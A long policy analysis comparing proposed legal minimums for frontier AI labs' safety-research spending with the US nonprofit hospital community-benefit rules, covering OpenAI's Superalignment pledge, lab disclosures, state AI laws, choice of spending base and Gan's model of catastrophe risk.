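# Requiring frontier AI labs to fund safety research: what the record of nonprofit hospitals shows

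## The proposed obligation and the hospital precedent

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Some researchers and campaigners want the law to make these companies devote a fixed share of their resources to safety research, work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, including by escaping human control. The share could be a percentage of a lab's revenue, research budget or compute (the processing time it uses on AI chips). Some versions add a duty of public access, which would require labs to let outsiders use a set portion of their compute.

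The United States has run a comparable arrangement in another industry since the 1950s. Slightly more than half of the country's roughly 5,000 community hospitals are private nonprofits, according to *Tax Administration* (2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. These hospitals pay no federal income tax. In return, the government expects them to provide community benefit, which includes free treatment for poor patients, training for doctors and local health programmes. Federal law has never stated how much each hospital must provide. The hospitals' tax filings, and the research on them, therefore show what organisations do under a public duty whose amount and definition are both loose.

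### What the proposals would require

The most detailed version for AI is in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory ideas published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It proposes two spending floors (legal minimums for spending on a stated purpose), both measured in compute. Each lab would have to use at least a stated fraction of its chips to serve outside customers. It would also have to use at least a stated fraction for safety research, or donate that compute to nonprofits that do such research. By default the lab would publish the results and code of its safety work, and outside auditors with much the same access as its own staff would check the split.

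The group wants these floors to slow the race as well as to fund safety, because chips that a lab must give to customers and safety researchers cannot train its next model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had already asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research spending to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, prefer incentives to a standing minimum. Under their proposal, the government would encourage labs to move compute and staff towards customers or safety once the automation of AI research passed a risk threshold.

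Current American rules require none of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among state laws on adopting and publishing safety frameworks, the documents in which a lab explains how it will manage dangerous models. Six AI and chip companies went a little further in September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and committing to internal controls and independent audits. As Gan points out, the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

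### Why a lab might spend too little on safety

A lab uses its compute mainly for serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models for paid work such as answering questions and writing code. Capability research makes models more powerful or speeds up their development. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a lab can raise the share for safety only by taking chips from serving customers, which reduces revenue immediately, or from capability research, which delays its next model while rivals continue with theirs.

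The economic argument for a legal duty starts from that rivalry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the future profits of all three. In choosing its speed, each lab counts only its own third of the expected loss that its speed adds, and ignores the harm to people outside the industry. But it keeps the whole advantage of finishing earlier, including better odds of commercial leadership. In the model's main scenario, the racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research shares, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 percent. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone reduces the risk much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

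Those percentages come from assumptions that Gan borrows from an AI Futures Project scenario, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't measure real labs. The model also holds each lab's safety share fixed and lets the lab choose only its speed, but its reasoning extends easily to safety spending. A lab that moves chips into safety research bears all of the resulting lost sales or slower progress, while the reduction in danger is spread across its competitors and the public. Gan's results also give supporters of a floor reason for caution. Requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, because the labs keep racing with the rest.

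Competition can push firms' safety investment in different directions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. The product firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates further down the chain. The paper considers everyday harms, such as toxic output and misinformation, but frontier labs are in the provider's position.

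Staff at the labs have described the same problem. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by Fist and colleagues' count, asked the US government to help build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research through international coordination. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Their letter is evidence of what insiders believe about competitive pressure, but it contains no estimate of how much safety research that pressure displaces.

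### How hospitals came by their duty

Congress never listed hospitals among the organisations that the tax code exempts. They qualify as "charitable" organisations under section 501(c)(3), which left the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to decide what makes a hospital charitable. Its early answer was *Rev. Rul. 56-185* (1956), a revenue ruling, which is an official interpretation of the tax code for a particular set of facts. The ruling set four general conditions. A hospital had to be a nonprofit organised to care for the sick. It had to operate "to the extent of its financial ability" for people who could not pay. It could not reserve its facilities for a favoured group of doctors, and it could not pass its earnings to private individuals.

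The second condition was a duty to provide charity care, which today means free or discounted treatment for patients who qualify under a hospital's written policy. Even this stricter rule set no minimum amount. A low record of charity did not by itself disqualify a hospital, and a nominal record was enough where the community had no demand for free care. But the IRS did not allow a hospital to refuse patients in need who could not pay, or to count unpaid bills as charity if it expected everyone to pay.

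In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes mainly for older and for poorer Americans. Wider insurance substantially reduced the need for charity care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026). Four years later the IRS changed the test in *Rev. Rul. 69-545* (1969), which describes two imaginary hospitals. Hospital A has 250 beds, a board of prominent local citizens, and staff privileges open to all qualified doctors in the area. It treats everyone who needs emergency care, but for other treatment it ordinarily admits only people who can pay and refers the rest to another hospital. Hospital B has 60 beds and once belonged to five doctors, who still control it. They sit on its board with their accountant and lawyer, rent offices there below the market rate, and have told ambulance crews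 to take emergencies elsewhere.

The IRS held that Hospital A deserved exemption and Hospital B did not, and it deleted the 1956 requirement of free or below-cost care. The features that separated the two became the community benefit standard, which the IRS now presents as six factors:

- an emergency room open to everyone, regardless of ability to pay;
- a board of directors drawn from the community;
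- an open medical staff policy;
- hospital care for all patients able to pay, including through Medicare and Medicaid;
- use of surplus funds to improve facilities, equipment and patient care;
- use of surplus funds to advance medical training, education and research.

A hospital can lack some of these factors and keep its exemption, because the IRS weighs all the facts and circumstances of each case. Charity care is no longer required, but it still counts significantly in a hospital's favour. The two factors on surplus funds give credit for spending that a growing hospital would want to do anyway. A rule for labs that gave credit for "research" without saying which kind would have the same weakness.

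Groups representing poor patients sued in the early 1970s, arguing that the new standard was inconsistent with the idea of charity and beyond the agency's powers. None succeeded, according to Health Progress, the magazine of the Catholic Health Association. In *Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization v. Simon*, a federal appeals court described the free-care rule as long-established policy but accepted the broader reading of "charitable" as permissible. The tax agency had thus removed the most concrete part of the duty by reinterpreting one word, without a vote in Congress. A safety mandate that let an agency define "safety research" would carry the same risk.

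In 2008, almost forty years after the 1969 ruling, the IRS began requiring nonprofit hospitals to report their community benefits, bad debts, Medicare costs and collection practices on Schedule H of their annual tax return (Form 990). Two years later, the Affordable Care Act added Section 501(r) to the tax code. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Improve Oversight of Hospitals' Tax-Exempt Status* (2020) lists the section's four duties. Every three years, a hospital must assess its community's health needs and plan how to address them. It must publish a written financial assistance policy that states who qualifies for help and how it calculates their costs. It may not charge those patients more than it charges people with insurance. Before it takes extraordinary steps to collect a debt, such as a lawsuit, it must determine whether the patient qualifies for help. Congress also required the IRS to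 review each hospital's community benefit activities at least once every three years.

All four duties concern procedure, and an official can fairly easily confirm that a policy exists. GAO contrasts this with community benefit itself, which is hard to verify because the law does not specify which services qualify. Neither the community benefit standard nor Section 501(r) requires a hospital to devote a minimum percentage of its spending or income to the public, although some states have set their own minimums. In 2020 GAO asked Congress to consider specifying which services are sufficient, but Congress had not done so by April 2023. The Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA (2025), still found the definition too vague for hospitals or the IRS to apply easily.

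### Hospital rules and their nearest equivalents for a lab

| Hospital element | Nearest equivalent for a frontier lab |
|---|---|
| Tax exemption, the public's side of the bargain | None for most labs |
| Charity care | Safety research, or free and discounted access to models |
| Community benefit as a whole | Everything a lab might report as serving the public |
| Surplus spent on the hospital's own facilities and research | Capability research reported as safety research |
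| Community health needs assessment | A published plan of the risks that the lab's safety research will address |
| Written financial assistance policy | A published rule on what counts as safety research and who gets access |
| Limits on charges and debt collection | Limits on the price and terms of public access |
| Schedule H | Verified compute allocation disclosure: a regular, independently audited report of how a lab divides its compute among uses |
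| IRS review every three years | Inspection by a regulator or outside auditors |

Labs and hospitals match best in the procedural rows. A lab can write a plan or fill in a form as easily as a hospital can, and the state AI laws already require labs to publish similar documents. The match is weaker for the bargain, what is counted, and the pace of events.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nonprofit hospitals owe community benefit in exchange for tax advantages. The old justification for exempting charities, which GAO traces to a 1938 congressional report, is that the public gets the lost tax revenue back as services the government need not buy and as a gain in general welfare. Nonprofit hospitals pay no federal income tax or unemployment insurance tax, receive tax-deductible donations, and borrow more cheaply through tax-exempt bonds. Together these benefits are worth billions of dollars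 a year. Congress can use their value to set the size of the duty, and a pending bill, H.R. 3019, would do so by requiring hospitals to spend at least the value of their exemptions. The government can also withdraw the benefits as a penalty. Most frontier labs are ordinary taxable companies without these benefits, so a minimum for safety spending would rest on the state's power to regulate. It would need its own argument for the size of the share and its own penalties.

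The second difference is that charity care can be counted case by case, each with a patient, a treatment and a bill that the hospital has reduced or cancelled, while research has no such unit. A lab can count chip-hours, but somebody has to decide whether each job was safety research, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability. The lab also knows far more about the work than any regulator does. On Gan's reading of its securities filing, Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and does not assess it workload by workload. Its estimate of the share that goes to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week. Safety research may be closer to the parts of community benefit that hospitals describe in words. On Schedule H, a hospital can describe how it used surplus funds to improve its facilities without stating an amount, which GAO criticised in 2023.

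The third difference is that AI labs change faster than hospitals. When GAO examined hospitals in September 2020, the newest community benefit figures it had were for 2016. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still relying on estimates for 2021 and 2022. Delays of that length matter less for hospitals, whose work and budgets change gradually. OpenAI, by contrast, has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, which Gan treats as a fast case. At that rate, spending would grow 64-fold in the three years the IRS has for each round of hospital reviews, and a safety share reported four years late would be too old to show how the company currently operates.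 The industry's small size would make more frequent reporting easier. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, and a regulator could collect monthly or quarterly figures from five companies far more easily than the IRS could from some 2,500 hospitals.

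## What labs have promised and what they spend now

Federal rules impose a duty on nonprofit hospitals but don't set an amount. In the best-known safety promise by a frontier lab, OpenAI named an amount, 20 percent, but didn't explain how to count it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than the people who build them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who ran the company's research on getting AI systems to follow human intentions, known as alignment. They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of compute, so the team needed chips more than most safety researchers did. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years in *Introducing Superalignment*.

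The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, whatever it might buy later. The timetable was less clear. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune magazine that its members never learned how the compute would be spread over the four years (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The company might have meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent a year adding up to 20, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

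On any of these readings, the promised compute becomes a smaller share of the lab's total as the lab grows. Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge, and that its compute then tripled every year. Its spending on compute has grown roughly that fast, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Over four years the company would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. If the promise meant giving the problem 20 units every year, OpenAI could have kept it with 80 units, or 2 percent of the total. If it meant 5 units a year, 20 units would have been enough, or half a percent.

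All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra chip time for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The team published a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever left the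 company and Leike resigned two days later, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25, which was less than a year old, and moved its members to other jobs.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. If OpenAI had planned to provide the compute slowly, little would have arrived in the first ten months anyway. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it might have counted other teams' compute towards the pledge. But Leike complained about the shortage under his own name, and repeatedly refusing requests for compute is hard to reconcile with working towards a quota. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could still say by then that it had kept the promise. Outsiders would have no figures to check that claim against. A law that copied the pledge's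 wording would also leave unclear which compute is covered, when it must be provided, and whose use of it counts.

### What labs disclose now

Among frontier AI labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only Anthropic is known to have published the share of its research compute that goes to safety.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company published the figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

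That is 6 percent of research and development, which leaves out the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of everything Anthropic runs must be lower. If research and development took 60 percent of the company's compute, an estimate for 2025 that Gan cites, safety work took about 3.6 percent of the total. Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3.6 percent of that is about $360 million. This figure is only a rough guide to the scale, because it combines one week's labels, an estimate for the previous year and a quarterly bill. The sums involved will grow quickly, however. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), and one percentage point of that would be more than $5 billion.

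Anthropic also chose which week to measure. A week when staff are testing a new model before release could look quite different from one when a large training run takes most of the chips. The company plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work on its premises and monitor the measurements, which would make the results more credible. It expects the numbers would change if labs agreed to slow down together.

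Anthropic has not offered to make that change alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The commentary concludes that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also criticises the filing for playing down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Companies have reasons to sound ordinary to investors, so the filing may understate what Anthropic's managers would do. Even so, it gives outsiders no reason to expect the safety share to rise while competition continues.

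The other available figures measure something close to safety spending, or come from models and hypothetical examples. Gan collects estimates of research compute and derives a bound from Anthropic's filing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports how much compute OpenAI's monitoring adds. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, invented two compute reports to illustrate what a lab could disclose.

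| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Safety work in Anthropic's research and development compute, 13–20 July 2026 | Disclosed by the lab |
| At least 62% in 2025, at least 73% in the first half of 2026 | Anthropic's compute spending on everything except paying customers | Derived from the lab's filing by Gan |
| About 60% | Research and development in Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | Estimated |
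| About 75% in 2024, about 50% in 2025 | Research and development in OpenAI's compute spending | Estimated |
| About 20% | Compute overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring, August 2026 | Disclosed by the lab, but for monitoring |
| 5% | Safety research in all of a lab's compute | Assumed in Gan's model |
| 66% | Capability research in a lab that is not slowing down | Invented as an example by Dean and Larsen |

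Gan obtains the 73 percent by subtraction. Anthropic's accounts imply that paying customers used at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. That remainder includes capability research, but also free users, the staff's own use of the models and some safety work, so it is not a research share. The figure is useful to a legislator mainly because it shows how much compute a lab could move into safety research without reducing what paying customers use. The accounts do not show how much of that compute already goes to safety.

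Gan's 5 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are shares of different totals. Gan's model starts with 50 percent of all compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore gets about 9 percent of research compute (5 of every 55 units), compared with the 6 percent Anthropic disclosed for that week in July.

The 20 percent that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is the extra compute it needs for its new safety monitoring, which it announced along with a pause in some of its frontier training. The number is the same as in its 2023 pledge but refers to something different. Monitoring may reduce danger as much as research does, but if a mandate counted it, a lab with OpenAI's overhead might meet a fairly high minimum without starting any new research.

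Other outsiders have looked for substitutes for the missing compute figures. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) used rough staff numbers and suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A headcount depends on job titles and leaves out the compute each person uses. But some safety work needs skilled people far more than chips, and a headcount reflects that work better than a compute share does.

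*How much of AI labs research is safety* collected the titles and dates of research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. It then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time. The study acknowledges that the companies are hard to compare, because a paper in DeepMind's index is a different kind of output from a post on the front page of a company's website. A more serious problem is that publications probably overstate the share of a lab's research that concerns safety, because labs have commercial reasons to keep capability results secret and few reasons to hide safety results.

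### The OpenAI Foundation's commitment

OpenAI's other large promise came from its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept control of the business and received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. It announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which OpenAI described as a protective layer for society, similar to what the cybersecurity industry provides for the internet.

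The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is far larger than any known safety budget, but the announcement didn't say how the money would be divided between the two areas or how much would be spent each year. Resilience can also include work other than safety research, such as protecting banks or power grids from AI-assisted attacks. The money comes from the Foundation's wealth, so the pledge doesn't change how the company divides its chips. A grant can pay for an outside researcher's salary and cloud computing, but the researcher can't use OpenAI's unreleased models unless the company agrees. A mandate on the lab's own compute would therefore cover something the pledge does not, and a regulator would need to decide whether a lab may count its parent's grants toward the requirement.

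### What law and agreements require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that under the law's approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law does not set an amount, share or staffing level for safety research. It created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the cluster would be a state facility and would not take chips from the labs.

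New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law. The main duties in both states concern documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits, so a lab could meet them with a very small safety research budget. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, and objects that the state laws do not guarantee that a published framework is adequate.

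SB 53 could indirectly make a spending commitment enforceable, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a lab wrote a safety share into its framework, California could penalise it for falling short, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge appeared only in a blog post. But the law does not require a lab to include such a number, and a lab that did could later change its framework by publishing the new version with its reasons. ARI sees the same weakness in self-regulation generally, since developers can revise their safety commitments whenever they like.

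The White House accord of September 2026 contains four voluntary commitments, and in December the six signatories agreed dates for them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these steps includes a budget. The internal team would require some spending on staff, but a company could satisfy that commitment with a handful of people who monitor existing models.

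Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

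The main provisions of these bills set no minimum for safety research. The SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth could still affect spending indirectly, because a lab that had to slow down would have spare chips. The lab could use those chips for safety research, but it could equally sell access to them.

Two of the proposals from outside Congress also let the labs decide how much to spend on safety research. Fist and colleagues, in a report for the think tank IFP, ask Congress to legislate on transparency about how labs manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and specify how their models should behave. ARI would have developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, and report any material change within four business days. Those filings would give a regulator auditable figures from the labs, and a later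 law could add the safety share to them.

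## Choosing the base and the size of the share

A law requiring labs to spend a share on safety research would have to name a base, the total to which the percentage applies. The proposals for AI use a lab's research budget or its compute. Texas bases its minimum for nonprofit hospitals on revenue. Under one of the state's tests, a hospital must provide charity care and other community benefit worth 5 percent of net patient revenue, the money it expects to collect from patients and insurers after discounts. The base can matter as much as the percentage, because it determines which labs owe a lot and how they could understate the total.

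### Revenue, research budget or compute

Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because outside accountants already audit it at many companies and investors want it to be high. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a lab's next model might be. Two labs with the same research programme would owe different amounts if one had more subscribers, and a lab that spent years on research before selling anything would owe almost nothing during those years.

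A lab can also lower its reported revenue. If it sells models through a cloud company, the contract determines whether it records the customer's full payment or only the part it keeps. Google DeepMind raises a harder problem because it belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. A regulator would have to choose between Alphabet's whole revenue and an estimate of what AI contributes. Alphabet could keep that estimate low by adding AI features to existing products without charging for them.

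A lab's research budget is closer than its revenue to the activity that creates the danger. It includes salaries and data as well as chips, and a lab has one whether or not it sells anything. However, research spending is harder to verify. The same engineers often improve a model and build products on it, so a lab could reduce its research budget by recording more of their pay as product development, without changing anyone's work. American tax law gives labs a reason to report more research, because companies can claim a credit for research spending. The mandate and the credit wouldn't define research in exactly the same way, but a regulator could ask a lab to explain a large gap between the amounts it reported for each.

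Compute is the hardest base for a frontier lab to avoid, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. Counting chip-hours also avoids arguments about price, which is useful because some labs buy computing from their own shareholders. The base works for a lab without revenue too. But it doesn't count staff, so a lab could meet a compute floor while cutting its safety team.

Labs use several generations of chips, so Dean and Larsen would convert every chip-hour into a common unit, such as the output of Nvidia's H100 chip. A lab with 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that are three times as fast has the capacity of 400,000 old chips. If the law counted raw chip-hours instead, the lab could meet a 25 percent floor by giving safety researchers 50,000 old chips, an eighth of its capacity.

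Labs would also have a reason to define idle chips broadly if the law left them out of the base. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical report, 7 percent of the lab's compute is idle, a category that covers spares, downtime and new racks that have not started work. A lab might also run experiments on chips outside the company and leave that compute out of its total. Dean and Larsen count this among the evasions that worry them most, partly because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They would have the company state explicitly in each report that it isn't doing this.

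Compute is probably the best of the three bases for a frontier lab, since it applies even to labs without sales and an inspector can count it. Because a compute requirement would not measure staffing, a law could add a second, smaller minimum for safety staff.

### The proposed percentages

The best-known figure, a third of research budgets, comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. They noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, and they chose a third because it was comparable to what the same organisations spent on making AI more capable. They did not estimate how much research the problems need. Their list of problems is broad,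 from understanding models' inner workings to reducing bias and defending society against AI-assisted attacks, so a lab could count more spending towards this third than towards a floor for safety research alone.

The AI Futures Project suggested that a lab devote at least 25 percent of its compute to safety work whose code and results it publishes, and at least 70 percent to serving outside customers, which would also widen public access. These minimums would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, unpublished safety work and all other internal uses. The group offered the numbers as examples after most of a week's work and wants the government to adjust them as it measures how capable models are.

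Most of the slowdown the group wants would come from the customer floor. If Congress adopted the safety floor without the customer floor, a lab could take the extra chips from its customers and continue capability research at full speed.

In November 2026 two members of the group, Dean and Larsen, proposed a more direct method, which is to limit the share of compute that goes to capability research and let the lab choose how to use the rest. In their example, capability research falls from about two thirds of compute to 20 percent, the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year.

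A safety floor gives a lab a reason to understate its total compute, while a cap on capability research gives it a reason to overstate the total, so that the same research looks like a smaller share. A law that applied both rules to the same reported total would make either kind of misstatement less attractive.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum share that would apply only once models reach a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power. By ptd's reading of industry documents, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, and 25 is the midpoint.

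The threshold of 205 comes from estimating when an AI attack could cause as much damage as the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In ptd's account, the most damaging AI attack so far was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion, more than a hundred times as much. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, but concedes that this is a heavy simplification. About seven doublings from 169 gives a score near 205.

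The nuclear analogy fits some kinds of safety spending better than others. A plant's safety budget buys equipment that engineers already know how to build, such as containment structures and backup cooling. The closest AI equivalent is monitoring models in use, for which OpenAI already uses about 20 percent extra compute. Nobody has a comparable list of what research into unsolved problems needs and how much it costs. ptd also calls the proposal "obviously, not enough", because AI that outperforms top experts might arrive at about 210 points, only five points after the floor takes effect. The argument for the proposal is that labs might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter commitments.

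### What the rules would cost one lab

One hypothetical lab has $40 billion in revenue, a $30 billion research budget and a $35 billion compute bill. The research budget and compute bill overlap because $21 billion of the compute, or 60 percent, goes to research. Salaries, data and other costs make up the other $9 billion of the research budget. A second, younger hypothetical lab has $100 million in revenue, a $3 billion research budget and a $2 billion compute bill.

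| Rule | Large lab must spend | Young lab must spend |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the research budget | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 25 percent of compute | $8.75 billion | $500 million |
| 5 percent of revenue, the Texas hospital rate | $2 billion | $5 million |

The revenue rule would change little at either lab. If the large lab already spent 6 percent of its research budget on safety, the share of research compute that Anthropic disclosed for one week in July, it would be spending $1.8 billion and would need to add only $200 million. The young lab would owe one six-hundredth of its research budget, even if its models were as dangerous as the large lab's.

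The other two rules would cost the large lab similar amounts but change its work in different ways. Under the research rule, it could hire people, pay outside laboratories or buy data. Under the compute rule, it would have to use chips. If 6 percent of its research compute now goes to safety, it spends about $1.3 billion on safety compute, and the floor would require almost seven times as much. The compute floor would also rise with sales, even if the lab's research did not grow, because the base includes chips that serve customers.

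Adding the 70 percent customer floor would require the large lab to spend $24.5 billion of its compute bill on customers and $8.75 billion on published safety work, leaving $1.75 billion for everything else. Capability research now takes nearly $20 billion, so it would fall by more than 90 percent.

### Who gives up the chips

Gan models a single lab to compare taking extra safety chips from customers with taking them from capability research. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate the coding in AI research to when AI outperforms top experts. The reference case is the 50/5/45 split between capability research, safety research and customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months.

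By catastrophe, Gan means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up every month that a dangerous model is in use. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated chips, because a lab learns some of it by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If *s* is that share, the speed of learning relative to the reference case is

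½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Doubling safety's share from the reference 5 percent to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Raising it to 25 percent speeds up learning by about 62 percent.

A regulator in the model looks for the split that makes catastrophe least likely, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period (about two months' worth), and no stage of AI progress may be delayed by more than 12 months.

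Taking chips for safety research from customers reduces their service but leaves capability research on schedule. If the chips come from capability research instead, progress slows. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, and compute keeps growing, so halving capability research's share delays the end of the period by only about four months. Slower progress keeps dangerous AI models in use for longer at each stage, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the next stage. On balance, a chip taken from capability research reduces the risk by 25 percent more than a chip taken from customers.

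The slowdown also hurts customers. Better models reach them later, and they wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its chips and the lab can use them to serve customers. The harm from the second delay depends on how many of the chips customers could use. The break-even point is Gan's funding threshold, 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. If customers could use more than that after the period ended, the delay would hurt them enough that the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well. In the model, customers end up with 95 percent of compute if they can absorb everything and 45 percent if they can use no larger share than before. A regulator would have to guess future demand to decide where the compute for safety should come from.

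The threshold also depends on the assumptions. If customers could lose 34.5 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent, the threshold would rise above 100 percent, and capability research should give up compute at any level of demand. The same is true if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the lab's compute. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research, because at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes more than capability research, whose actual share could be below 64 percent. The hypothetical large lab is also below 64 percent, with about 56 percent of its compute in capability research.

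If the added safety compute comes only from serving customers and the safety share stays constant, the permitted sacrifice raises that share from 5 to 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. The same sacrifice achieves more if the lab makes it early. In the best schedule of this kind that Gan tested, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and drops in steps to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the probability to 51 percent. Early safety knowledge reduces all later risk, and customers lose less at the start, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

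This timing is a reason not to start the floor late. ptd's floor would begin when models were already close to outperforming top experts, and rise from there. In Gan's model, most of the opportunity has passed by that stage. A rising floor could make sense if better models made safety research much more productive, but its productivity would have to more than triple over the period. That is possible, since AI systems may do much of the research themselves.

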